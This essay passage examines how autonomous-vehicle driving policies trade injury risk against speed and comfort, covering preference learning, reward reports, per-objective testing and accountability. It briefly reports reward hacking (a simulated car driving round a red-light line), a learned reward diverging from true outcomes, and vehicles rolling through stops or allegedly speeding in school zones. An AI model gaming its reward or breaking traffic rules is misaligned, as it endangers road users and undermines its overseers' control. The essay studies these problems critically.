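A comfort setting mainly affects the person who chose it, but an aggressive one also affects people outside the car. Suppose passengers could set w, the weight that determines how the car trades off injury risk against travel time when it passes the parked vans. If a passenger sets w to 0.2, the car keeps its speed. She saves four seconds, while the risk of serious injury to someone stepping out rises from 2 to 10 in a million.

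If one passenger in ten chose this and the rest let the car slow down, the fleet of 10,000 cars would cause about 102 serious injuries a year instead of 73. A passenger can accept danger for herself but not for other people, such as a woman behind a van.

An aggressive setting differs from the choice human drivers already make, within the law, about how fast to go, even if the setting stays within the range of lawful human driving and so adds no new kind of risk. A human driver makes that choice on a particular street and can change her mind when she sees a child. A company defines the setting once and installs it in thousands of cars, after it has had time to test what the setting does to other people. Pedestrians also can't tell which setting an approaching car is using, so someone who has learned that a company's cars usually stop early may step out in front of one whose passenger is in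 a hurry.

Tesla's supervised driving software already offers selectable profiles. In October 2025 the company introduced one called Mad Max, which drove faster than the others, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Tesla for information about it. Unlike a robotaxi passenger, the person who picks the profile is also expected to watch the road and intervene.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), opened on 9 October, concerns a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. It covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and lists no crashes or injuries. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the agency is still reviewing the petition and has not established that the cars were speeding. NHTSA's file doesn't link the alleged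 speeding to a profile chosen by a passenger. If the allegation is correct, the fault is more basic than a badly designed profile, because the cars break a limit that no setting should be able to change.

### Adjusting comfort and pace above a safety floor

A safer design would let passengers adjust only comfort and pace, above a fixed safety floor. The car would first discard every action that put anyone at too much risk or broke an important traffic rule. The passenger's weights would only affect the choice among the remaining actions:

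A_safe = all actions a with risk to j ≤ dⱼ for every road user j, and no serious rule violation

action = the a in A_safe with the highest λ₁ × comfort + λ₂ × pace

Here dⱼ is the highest permitted risk to road user j, and the passenger can change only λ₁ and λ₂. The risk limits filter the options as a ranking of objectives does, and the passenger controls the last stage. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) proposes a similar order for ethical agents in general, with a hard filter for non-negotiable constraints before any other ethical consideration.

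At the parked vans, a cap of 2 injuries per million passes rules out maintaining speed. A passenger in a hurry could have the car slow down, which would add 4 seconds, and one who wanted a gentler ride could have it crawl, which would add 20. Either choice would keep the risk to the person behind the van within the cap. If no action met the cap, the car would take the least risky one, regardless of the passenger's weights.

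A regulator would have to set a cap that is acceptable even if every passenger chose the fastest setting, rather than count on most people choosing a moderate pace. Many passengers probably would choose the fastest setting, since it saves them time and strangers bear most of the risk. Average risk would then rise towards the cap.

Prioritising comfort can also cause harm. The comfort reward used by Surmann and colleagues penalises sudden changes in speed, so a car with a high comfort weight could brake too gently for a pedestrian. The filter therefore has to discard gentle braking when firm braking is needed, which it can only do if the car's risk estimates are accurate.

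### Copying what most people do

A safety floor prevents the passenger from setting the level of risk to pedestrians, but somebody still has to set it. Researchers have tried to learn such choices from human behaviour. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2018) assumes that most human behaviour is ethical, regardless of the person's goal. Its method estimates how often people take each action in a given state and compares these frequencies with the policy.

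The method subtracts a penalty from the reward if people almost never take an action and the policy takes it more often than they do. It adds a bonus if people nearly always take an action and the policy takes it less often. The penalty and bonus are both proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference that self-play researchers later used to keep a policy close to human driving. Otherwise the reward stays the same, so the policy can differ from people in matters of skill or taste.

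Suppose an injured cat lies in the lane, and people drive over it 2 per cent of the time and otherwise change lanes. If the policy drives over it 80 per cent of the time, the divergence is 2.63, so the policy receives a large penalty. At 10 per cent, the divergence is only 0.08. The penalty may then be too small to outweigh what the car gains by staying in its lane, unless the designer multiplies it by a large number, which is another weight that somebody has to choose.

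Wu and Lin tested the method on a simple simulated road. The car lost 20 points for a collision and gained 0.5 for driving straight, with no penalty for hitting injured cats. Ethics shaping greatly reduced the number of cats hit without a significant change in collisions. In another task, shaping increased the number of elderly people with dementia the car rescued after they were stranded in traffic.

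Two researchers generated the "human" data for these experiments with rules they wrote, rather than collecting it from people. One rule put avoiding cats ahead of avoiding other cars, so the policy learned the researchers' own ethical ranking. With real data, the policy could learn drivers' bad habits, which is also a problem when self-play is anchored to human driving.

### Learning weights from comparisons

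People can also compare finished drives, which lets them reject common bad habits. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) combines demonstrations with comparisons. It first infers a separate reward function from each expert's demonstrations. A person then repeatedly picks the better of two examples of the policy's behaviour, and the method uses these choices to learn how much weight each reward should get.

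The method assumes that people usually prefer the example with the higher weighted return, but sometimes make mistakes. If w is the vector of weights and r(A) is the vector of returns from example A, the probability that someone prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · (r(A) − r(B))))

This is called the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose A has returns of 2 for safety and 0 for speed, while B has 0 and 2. Someone with weights of 0.8 on safety and 0.2 on speed would choose A about 77 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite weights about 23 per cent. If both sets of weights seem equally likely at first, one choice of A raises the probability of the weights that favour safety from 50 to 77 per cent, and a second raises it to 92 per cent. To reduce the number of questions, the method looks for pairs whose answers will rule out as many sets of weights as possible.

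In one test, an agent in a small grid had to rescue six lost people and fight a fire. After 25 comparisons, MORAL's agent rescued 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 time steps on the fire. A method that learned a single reward from 1,000 comparisons rescued almost as many people, 5.62, but spent only about 12 steps on the fire. MORAL had an advantage in this test because it was also given demonstrations of rescuing and a ready-made reward for firefighting.

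Peschl and colleagues also tested what happens when someone gives deliberately harmful answers. In one set of demonstrations an agent helped people, and in another it cleaned, but in both it avoided breaking vases. The researchers then gave answers that always favoured breaking more vases, and the agent still broke fewer as training went on. Both learned rewards discouraged breaking vases, and their weights could not be negative, so no combination of the rewards could encourage it.

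A driving policy could use the same principle. If every expert slows down for pedestrians, later comparisons could settle disagreements about pace without teaching the car to endanger pedestrians. But a bad habit that all the experts share would be just as hard to correct. The protection also disappears if designers add an objective that ignores the shared norm. When Peschl and colleagues added a delivery reward with no term for vases, policies that gave deliveries more weight tended to break more vases. A reward for punctuality could weaken a car's consideration for pedestrians in the same way.

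Programs, not people, provided all the demonstrations and answers. When just a tenth of the answers were random, the learned behaviour matched the intended preferences much less closely, and real people are unlikely to be perfectly consistent.

### The Ethical Decision Head

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, used human judgements for emergencies in which braking can't prevent a collision. Their component is meant to take over from the car's normal driving software and choose between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right. It learns from a sum of three rewards:

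R = 0.3 × R_base + 0.7 × R_learned + λ × R_explicit

R_base covers basic safety. R_learned comes from a network trained with the Bradley–Terry model on human comparisons. R_explicit represents a moral theory, and λ, which is either 0 or 1, switches it on or off. In the utilitarian version, R_explicit decreases as the car hits more pedestrians. In the version the researchers call Kantian, it subtracts 100 points if the car swerves into a pedestrian.

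By default R_explicit is off, so human judgements have the most influence. The base term is only one term in a sum, so unlike a safety floor it doesn't rule out any action, although Mbrice and colleagues describe it as encoding hard safety constraints.

The researchers wrote 200 emergencies and described each one with 40 numbers, including the car's speed and how many pedestrians were in each path. They used 160 for training and 40 for testing. The policy made one choice per emergency and did not drive in a simulator. For the utilitarian test, the correct answer was the action that hit the fewest pedestrians, which was swerving left in 100 cases, staying on course in 60 and swerving right in 40. For the Kantian test, the correct answer was always to stay on course. The policy learned to do this, but the researchers treat the result only as a check that their software worked, because a program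 that ignored the scenario could do just as well.

With human feedback, the utilitarian policy chose correctly in 42.5 per cent of the test cases (17 out of 40). It never swerved left, so it could not have exceeded 50 per cent over all 200 scenarios, and its accuracy levelled off near that limit during training. A policy that always swerved left would have reached 50 per cent. When the researchers removed the human feedback and trained directly on the environment's reward, accuracy during training peaked at 90.3 per cent. It is fairer to compare this peak with the earlier plateau near 50 per cent than with the final test result, because both were measured during training.

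Mbrice and colleagues attribute the collapse to the raters who made the comparisons. They report that in about half of the scenarios the policy favoured self-sacrifice over minimising casualties, because the raters had rewarded apparent heroism. They also mention omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than harm caused by doing nothing. They conclude that the policy learned the ethics people practise rather than philosophers' definitions of ethics.

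### How much two raters can show

Only two people, recruited from a college population, made the comparisons. The researchers acknowledge that the results describe these two people's preferences and may not apply to anyone else. The 42.5 per cent figure also comes from only 40 test cases, so its margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way.

The results do not clearly support the explanation about heroism, even for these two raters. The correct answers depended only on how many pedestrians the car would hit, so sacrificing the occupants to spare pedestrians should often have counted as correct. Nor does a liking for heroism explain why the policy sometimes swerved right but never left. Omission bias could explain staying on course, but not swerving right. In the researchers' training curves, the learned reward levelled off while the true result kept getting worse, which they describe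 as overfitting to noise in the preferences. Too little data could therefore account for much of the collapse.

The low accuracy also doesn't mean that human feedback made the policy less ethical. The raters had to choose the more ethically appropriate behaviour and weren't told to minimise casualties. A policy that matched their judgements perfectly would still have scored badly wherever they disagreed with the utilitarian answer. Unsurprisingly, a policy does well on casualties when its reward already reflects them.

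The study shows how a training system can improve by its own measure while the outcome its designers care about gets worse. Designers who use human feedback should therefore keep measuring injuries separately. The study is much weaker evidence of what people want from cars because, like the Moral Machine, it covered only rare emergencies whose outcomes were certain.

A more useful study would have many people compare ordinary drives and learn weights on separate objectives, as MORAL does, instead of one overall score. If raters cared more about pedestrians than about occupants, the difference would appear as two weights that others could examine and dispute. The study would also have to include people who answer as pedestrians and cyclists. Mbrice and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Bonnefon and colleagues, who found that people favour casualty-minimising cars in the abstract but resist them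 when they or their families would be the passengers.

### Learning reasons instead of a score

A comparison between two drives records which one somebody preferred but not why. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis at Saarland University, Dargasz (2025) proposes that an agent should learn reasons. Her example is a robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. People may be in its way, and sometimes someone falls into the water and will drown without help.

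The robot stores its reasons as *default rules*, which hold unless a more important rule overrides them. One rule links a person in the water to a duty to rescue, and another links a person on the bridge to a duty not to push them off. If the robot passes a drowning person, a "moral judge", such as a group of people with a stake in the system, tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds the rule. The judge can also teach it which duty takes priority when it can't fulfil both.

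Reinforcement learning still handles the actions. One network learns to deliver packages and another to carry out rescues, while a filter can block moves that would push someone off the bridge. In traffic, a judge who saw a car pass parked vans too fast could teach it that a blocked view of the kerb is a reason to slow down. The rule would then apply wherever the view is blocked, whereas a comparison of two drives might only teach the policy to slow down on streets that look similar.

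Stated reasons are also easier to criticise than a learned score. Dargasz suggests that a robot that pushes someone off the bridge to save a person from drowning could be using sound moral reasoning. Many people would disagree, and the German ethics commission probably would too, since it rejects offsetting one victim against another. But because the priority is written down, critics can see what they disagree with and change it.

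One weakness of the design for driving is that the car has to recognise the relevant facts before any rule can apply. The thesis also discusses the objection that reasons don't account for consequences and their probabilities. For example, a rule about blocked views applies equally whether the risk of injury is 2 in a million or 10 in a million, so the car would still need a numerical limit to decide how much to slow down. In the first version of the system, the moral judge was also a program with fixed rules, so it is not yet clear how well the method works when people disagree or change their minds.

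### Training habits

Ghasemi and Crowley argue that rules fixed in advance often fail in ambiguous or changing situations, and that a single reward hides trade-offs and encourages policies that exploit it. Drawing on virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with character, they propose training habits that persist when incentives or other road users change. For example, a car trained to be considerate would still leave room for cyclists if its owner doubled the reward for punctuality.

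One of the methods they recommend keeps the policy close to a template of virtuous behaviour. Training maximises

expected return − λ × average squared difference from the template

where the difference is between the probabilities that the policy and the template give to each action. If the template lets a bus pull out 90 per cent of the time and the policy does so only half the time, the squared difference is 0.16 for letting it out and 0.16 for driving on. At 80 per cent, each falls to 0.01. The template doesn't have to drive well by itself, because the ordinary reward still teaches the car to reach its destination.

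This has the same structure as using recorded human driving as an anchor in self-play, except that designers choose a template they consider virtuous instead of copying typical behaviour. They still have to specify the template's action in each situation, which Ghasemi and Crowley admit is difficult in complex settings. Ghasemi and Crowley report no experiments of their own, but they describe an earlier one in which a single agent in a simplified role-playing game chose the virtuous action more often as λ increased.

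The virtue penalty is still one term in a sum, so a large enough gain in punctuality can outweigh it. Ghasemi and Crowley ask whether agents can use such methods without again reducing every ethical consideration to a single reward, and they leave the question open.

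## Testing and recording each objective

A trained policy may not follow the weights, ranking or limits that people chose for it. To check whether it does, an outsider needs separate test results for each objective and a record of the trade-offs the designers intended.

### Results for each objective and group

Suppose a company updates its driving policy and tests both versions over 10 million kilometres each, with these invented results:

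| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles seriously injured | 6 | 3 |
| Cyclists seriously injured | 2 | 2 |
| Pedestrians seriously injured | 2 | 4 |
| All serious injuries | 10 | 9 |
| Average trip | 20 minutes | 19 minutes |

The new version injured fewer people and arrived sooner, so it will score higher on any measure that penalises total injuries and travel time. But it injured twice as many pedestrians, and only people in vehicles benefited. Separate figures can also show a mixed result within one method, as with Pr-IQN, where masking raised both successful drives and collisions.

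The unit of measurement also matters. If the new version used motorways more often, it would meet fewer pedestrians, so its pedestrian injuries per kilometre could fall even if each encounter became more dangerous. Measuring injuries per encounter would reveal the increased danger.

Testers also have to decide whether to judge each drive or the average of all drives, since an average can meet a limit that some of the drives break. In *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI*, Mannion, Heintz and colleagues argue for judging each run separately where safety matters most. They consider averages more suitable for fairness, where benefits and burdens can even out over many decisions.

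### How much driving a claim needs

The pedestrian figures in the table are weaker evidence than they look. If both versions were equally dangerous to pedestrians, the new one would still account for at least four of the six injuries about a third of the time by chance. Serious injuries are so rare that even 10 million kilometres of driving provides little evidence about any one group of road users.

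A company might instead report that its cars have seriously injured nobody. If the true rate is r injuries per kilometre, and injuries happen independently, the chance of driving N kilometres without one is

P(no injuries) = e^(−rN)

If r is the rate of serious injuries per kilometre, the probability of having none in N kilometres falls to 5 per cent when rN is about 3. A company whose cars cause no serious injuries in N kilometres can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 3/N. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. To support a claim of at most one serious injury per 100 million kilometres, the cars must drive about 300 million kilometres without causing one. If one occurs, the distance needed rises to about 474 million kilometres.

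A policy that just meets the claimed rate will almost certainly fail this test, because it would cause three injuries on average over that distance. To have an even chance of passing, a policy would need an injury rate less than a quarter of the one claimed.

A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day covers 300 million kilometres in 150 days. Claims about particular groups can take much longer to test. Suppose the company also claims that its cars injure a cyclist at most once in every 10 million times they pass one, and each car passes five cyclists a day. The fleet then needs 30 million passes without an injury, which takes 600 days.

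The calculation assumes that the policy and its surroundings stay the same. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles are about 320 million kilometres, which would be just enough for the first claim if no such injury had occurred and one version of the software had driven the whole distance. A company that updates its policy every month has to show that the updates did not add risk before it can combine the mileage from different versions.

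Simulated driving is much cheaper, but even Gigaflow's 1.6 billion kilometres can only support claims about the simulator. Testers can also count more frequent events on real roads, such as near misses, but they need evidence of how often near misses of that kind lead to injuries.

### Benchmarks with separate objectives

Simulators used to compare driving policies often return a single reward. In *Deconstructing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, Ajridi, Röpke and colleagues show that the reward in one such simulator, DeepDrive Zero, is a weighted sum of progress, arrival, g-force and jerk, with collisions and lane violations added in the harder tasks. Their version returns these terms as a vector. The tasks are driving to a point, driving to a point without hitting a stationary bicycle, and crossing a junction where another car is also crossing.

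Questionable weights are easy to spot when the objectives are listed separately. In one of the weighted sums that Ajridi and colleagues tested at the junction, arriving has a weight of 10 and a collision has a weight of only 4.

The researchers compared an ordinary learning algorithm with a version that kept the vector and the running total for each objective. The two did about equally well with a weighted sum. In the bicycle task, they also tried a non-linear score that heavily penalised standing still. The ordinary algorithm applied this score at every step and learned to drive away from both the bicycle and its destination. The version with running totals learned steadily, but neither version learned to cross the junction.

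Ajridi and colleagues report these comparisons as one combined score, so readers can't see how often the cars hit the bicycle. They list the objectives separately only for a set of policies trained on the easiest task, which has no obstacles. The policy that drove most smoothly in that set stayed in roughly the same place. The benchmark also has no pedestrians or moving cyclists, so it can't show how a policy divides risk among road users.

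### Accounting for one decision

Test results describe many drives, but an investigator may want to know why a car braked on one occasion. *Reward decomposition* explains such a choice by comparing the estimated values of two actions separately for each objective. Juozapaitis and colleagues developed this kind of explanation in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019).

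An example from Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon's *Multi-objective reinforcement learning: an ethical perspective* (2024) can illustrate it. A passenger with back pain and little money is in no hurry, so the weights are 0.1 for speed, 0.5 for saving money and 0.4 for comfort. The car approaches a speed bump and can brake or accelerate. If we treat the example's rewards as estimated returns, the comparison is:

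| | Speed | Saving money | Comfort | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | −0.4 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 1.00 |
| Accelerate | 5.0 | −0.2 | −1.0 | 0.00 |
| Weighted advantage of braking | −0.54 | 0.30 | 1.24 | 1.00 |

Braking loses 0.54 points on speed. The gain in comfort alone outweighs this loss, but the gain in money alone does not. The shortest adequate explanation is therefore that braking was more comfortable. Juozapaitis and colleagues call this a *minimal sufficient explanation*.

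*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan et al., 2022) extends separate value estimates to algorithms in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value. It also proposes a measure of how much each part of the reward influences the policy's decisions, which engineers can use to find design faults.

These estimates don't prove what caused an action. When one network drives and another estimates value, the driving network's output may have depended on something the estimates don't reflect. Even if the car chooses directly from the estimates, as in Q-learning, they don't identify what in the scene produced them. For example, the comfort estimate for accelerating might have been low because a shadow looked like a bump. An investigator can test this by replaying the scene in a simulator without the shadow and checking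 whether the estimate rises.

The estimates can also be wrong. If the policy predicts a comfort return of 2.1 in a thousand similar situations, testers can compare that figure with the average return it received. The table has no column showing whether accelerating would have frightened a pedestrian beside the bump.

### Checking a reward by machine

Engineers can find some faults before they have a policy to test. Gu used model checking to search for a safe route and also to check the reward itself, written as a *reward automaton*, a small diagram of states with rules for moving between them. In the normal state, separate scores for safety, progress and comfort all rise steadily. When the car gets too close to an obstacle, the safety score falls and the other two stop rising.

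The designer can then have the software check that other rewards never make up for unsafe driving. Whenever the car is too close to an obstacle, this condition must hold:

w₁ × safety + w₂ × comfort + w₃ × progress ≤ 0

If a sequence of actions breaks a condition, the software can return that sequence as a counterexample. Such checks helped Gu find wrong weights, including some that let the accumulated reward for progress exceed the penalty for unsafe driving. The checks took less than 20 seconds in the one scenario tested, a left turn at a junction.

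The designer still has to think of the right conditions. In Gu's sample automaton, a collision divides the safety score by a large number, such as 100. A score of 40 then falls to 0.4, as intended. But if the car has spent so long near obstacles that its score is −40, a collision raises it to −0.4. To catch this error, the designer would have to add the condition that a collision always lowers the score.

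A proof also applies only to the model. When Gu made the simulated sensor readings less precise and less frequent, the car came closer to an obstacle than the safety threshold allowed, even though the software had proved its strategy collision-free.

### Comparing a ranking with people's judgements

Model checking can confirm that a reward follows a ranking, but people may disagree with the ranking. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021), a study at the self-driving company Motional, compared an expert ranking with people's judgments. Experts ranked 14 driving rules in a rulebook without seeing the survey data. The researchers then showed 65 people pairs of simulated drives through the same scene and asked which was more reasonable. They collected 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs from 92 scenarios.

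The rulebook could not rank 118 of the pairs, mostly because the drives broke rules with no order between them. For these the researchers used a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests learned from the answers. They also trained other methods on the answers and measured how often each one matched the crowd's overall preference:

| Method | Match with the crowd |
|---|---|
| Rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% |
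| Weighted sum of rule violations | 79.1% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 82.3% |
| Median participant | 84.1% |

Some of the mismatch reflects disagreement among the participants. The rulebook matched the crowd on 86.8 per cent of pairs where participants were nearly unanimous, but on only 57.4 per cent of pairs where they were almost evenly split.

The rulebook and the weighted sum scored about the same, but their mistakes were not equally serious. In one scenario, the weighted sum and the random forest both rated hitting a pedestrian as better than hitting a vehicle, while the rulebook and 29 of 34 participants rated it as worse. Overall accuracy counts this error the same as a disagreement about lane position.

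Strict ranking caused other errors. The experts had placed driving on the correct side of the road above keeping a distance from vehicles on the right. But in one pair, all 14 participants preferred the car straying slightly onto the wrong side to it passing much too close to a vehicle. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher rule that fall below a threshold learned from data. The answers also showed that the rulebook lacked a rule about giving way to pedestrians at crosswalks.

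Agreement with this crowd is limited evidence that a ranking is ethical. Participants needed more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, so people who only walk or cycle had no say. The scenes had no bicycles, traffic lights or stop signs, and some videos didn't clearly show whether the car had hit something. A regulator could use the same method with a broader group and then examine every case where the ranking differs from the majority's preference. Sometimes the regulator should change the ranking, but if most people preferred to save time by putting a cyclist at risk, the regulator would have good reason to keep it.

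### Reward Reports

Test results alone don't show whether a trade-off was deliberate. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed a standard document for recording what a system optimises and how that changes after release. An earlier white paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), includes vehicle transportation among its areas of application.

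A Reward Report has six sections, covering basic details, the purpose of the optimisation, the people and institutions affected, the technical design, evaluation, and maintenance. Designers have to explain how they scaled the terms of the reward. They also list *oversight metrics*, such as differences between groups of people, which they monitor but leave out of the reward. The maintenance section lists what would trigger a review and ends with a changelog, a dated list of changes and the reasons for them.

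Gilbert and colleagues wrote a sample report for MovieLens, a website that recommends films. They give the exact formula for ranking films, which puts 90 per cent of the weight on a user's predicted rating and 10 per cent on recent popularity, and explain that this blend improved user satisfaction. The changelog runs from 1997 to 2015. According to the section on performance metrics, popularity did not count before version 4.0, but the changelog entry for that version omits this, so someone who read only the changelog would miss a change to the reward.

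Their sample report for MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, has larger gaps. The engineering tricks field contains only "Not documented", and the limitations field is blank. A template can reveal missing information, but only the people who built the system can provide it.

For a driving policy, the record should let an outsider reconstruct each important trade-off. An entry for passing parked vans might look like this, using the earlier invented figures:

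| What to record | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Objectives and how to measure them | Serious injuries per million passes, by group of road user; seconds lost per pass |
| Rule for combining them | Lose as little time as possible with at most 2 injuries per million passes |
| Who chose the rule | The city's transport committee, with the date and the names of those who voted |
| Rejected alternatives | A limit of 1.9, which would prevent about 7 injuries a year and add 162,000 hours of travel |
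| Test results | Injuries and encounters for each group, with the version of the policy |
| Changes and reasons | Limit lowered near schools after parents reported near misses |

Recording the rejected alternative is especially useful because it shows what the committee knew when it chose. Gilbert and colleagues cover such alternatives only partly in their template, where they invite designers to compare how the system would behave under other specifications.

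### What vectors add to accountability

Mannion and colleagues claim that representing objectives as a vector directly improves transparency, accountability and human oversight. They offer no experiment to support this, and their argument is largely the same as the one Vamplew and colleagues make about explaining decisions.

Mannion and colleagues also suggest recording what happened separately from how bad it was. The simulator would record a collision as 1 and no collision as 0, and a separate process would decide how much a collision counts. An outsider could then recalculate the results with different weights, which is impossible if the log contains only a total. But a scrape and a fatal crash would both be recorded as 1, so a driving log would need several levels of severity.

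Even a complete vector doesn't show which weights led to a choice. Suppose an outsider knows the injuries and delays for all four ways of passing the vans and sees the car slow down. With a weighted sum, any weight between 0.5 and 58 would produce this behaviour, so the implied price of a serious injury could be from $2,500 to $290,000. The outsider needs the designers' record to learn which price they used and why.

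A company can also train with a vector reward and publish nothing. Xiaomi adds its objectives together for training, but outsiders can examine its trade-offs because it published the full reward. Without a law requiring disclosure, another company could keep every objective separate but release only an overall safety score, leaving outsiders with much less to examine.

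## Who answers for the trade-offs

A record can show that a committee chose a limit of 2 injuries per million passes. If a car that meets that limit hits a woman who steps out from behind a van, her family will still want to know who is to blame, who owes them an explanation and who will pay, and these may be different people.

### Cause, blame, explanation and payment

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The driver fled. The robotaxi stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

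The driver and the robotaxi both *caused* harm, meaning only that their movements injured someone. People are *blameworthy* if they knowingly or carelessly did wrong and could have avoided it. The driver who fled meets this condition. Whether anyone at Cruise is blameworthy depends on what its engineers knew, or should have known, about how the car would behave after an impact.

Cruise also had a duty to *explain* the crash to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), whoever was to blame. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began. Legal *liability* to pay compensation can fall on an insurer or a vehicle's owner who did nothing wrong.

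### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the makers of learning machines, unlike those of ordinary machines, can't fairly be held responsible for what their machines do. We hold people responsible only for what they can control, and controlling a machine requires being able to predict what it will do. The maker of a learning machine can't do this, because the machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned. He concluded that society has to either give up such machines or accept harm for which nobody is responsible.

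Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose a weapon bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers aren't to blame if they warned that it might attack the wrong targets, and the commander did not control its choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow argued that using such weapons is wrong because a just war requires somebody to answer for the deaths.

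This conclusion doesn't carry over directly to cars. A robotaxi isn't meant to kill anyone, and keeping it off the road leaves people at risk from human drivers. If driverless cars injured far fewer people, many of us would probably accept some crashes that nobody is to blame for, as we already do when a careful driver has a sudden heart attack.

### What the designers could have known

Engineers can often estimate how much harm a trained policy will cause, even though Matthias is right that they can't predict its every action. On the earlier invented figures, a fleet of 10,000 cars that keep their speed past parked vans causes about 292 more serious injuries a year than one whose cars slow down. A company that knowingly chose a reward favouring speed would be responsible for those extra injuries, even though it could not have predicted who would be hurt.

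How much designers can foresee depends on why the policy drives badly. If the reward ranks a harmful drive above a safe one, they can calculate this before training. Loopholes in the reward are harder to predict, as when the simulated car in Tartu drove round the end of a red-light line without being told to. But reward hacking is common enough that designers should look for it, and once they have seen the car do it, they can no longer claim to be surprised. If the policy has failed to learn, testing should reveal the common failures. Matthias's argument is most convincing for rare failures that careful testing would miss.

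In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci reply that the responsibility gap is four gaps with different remedies. A gap in *culpability* arises when harm occurs and nobody is blameworthy. A gap in *moral accountability* arises when the people involved cannot explain to others why the system acted as it did. The other two gaps concern *public accountability*, the duty of officials and institutions to explain themselves to the public, and *active responsibility*, the duty to prevent harm before it happens.

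An engineer who can't explain why a network braked may have done nothing wrong, but the passenger still has no explanation. Separate value estimates for each objective could help provide one. They would not help a city whose council bought driverless buses without asking how the buses trade delay against injury. Making an insurer pay every victim would matter a great deal to the victims, but it would not explain the braking or correct the council's failure to ask about the trade-off.

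### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes a standard with two conditions for keeping people responsible. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the moral reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. *Tracing* requires at least one person in the chain of design and operation to understand what the system can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for it.

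A policy fails the tracking condition if frightening a cyclist makes no difference to its reward or to any other part of the system. The tracing condition is not met if an engineer sets a tolerance of 0.2 standard deviations, as in Pr-IQN, and nobody has worked out how many injuries that tolerance allows. Both conditions are matters of degree, and the theory sets no threshold for either.

Putting a person in the car or at a remote desk doesn't by itself satisfy either condition. Someone who has watched a car drive well for hours may not react in time when it makes a mistake. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compared such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. They take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

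### Whether a policy can answer for itself

Engineers can lower a driving policy's reward after a crash, which changes its network's parameters, but this is training rather than punishment. The policy doesn't understand that it has wronged anyone and has nothing to compensate them with.

Evans and colleagues avoid assuming that a car needs free will or moral status to take ethical considerations into account. In their theory, the human designers, not the car, compare moral principles and choose the most acceptable one, and the car acts on it. On this view, the designers remain responsible for the principle.

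The law could still treat a car as a legal person, as it treats companies. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider such a status for the most sophisticated robots. The car could then hold insurance and pay claims. But its makers could give it too little money, and an injured person would be suing a defendant that can't decide to change its own reward.

"Building accountability in" can therefore only mean designing the car so that its makers and operators can answer for what it does. They need to know which version of the policy was driving, what it estimated for each objective, and who approved the trade-offs. A Reward Report can record that approval. Someone also needs the authority to withdraw the policy from use.

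### Tesla's rolling stops

The two best-documented cases in which American regulators questioned a company about its cars' traffic violations do not fit the responsibility gap neatly. In January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars that had a test version of its supervised driving software. Tesla explained in its recall report to NHTSA (22V-037) that the software could drive a car through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour without stopping.

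Tesla programmed this deliberately and released it in October 2020. The car rolled through only if the driver had enabled the function, which Tesla later tied to a selectable driving profile. The software also had to detect no relevant cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction. Visibility had to be good enough, and every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. If any condition failed, the car stopped completely.

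Tesla told drivers about the function. After NHTSA raised it in meetings in January 2022, Tesla agreed to disable it with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries linked to it. The recall report contains nothing about rewards or training, and a list of conditions this precise looks more like hand-written code than something a policy learned.

People at Tesla made the trade-off when they chose the 5.6 mph limit, but whether it was wrong is disputed. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that there had been no safety issue, because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear and nobody was there. Many human drivers do the same. But these conditions protected only people the car had detected, whereas a legal stop also protects someone it has missed.

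### Waymo and the school buses

When an American school bus stops with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, other drivers generally have to stop and wait until it has finished loading or unloading. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo that it had opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report that a Waymo car in Atlanta had failed to do so. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely occurred.

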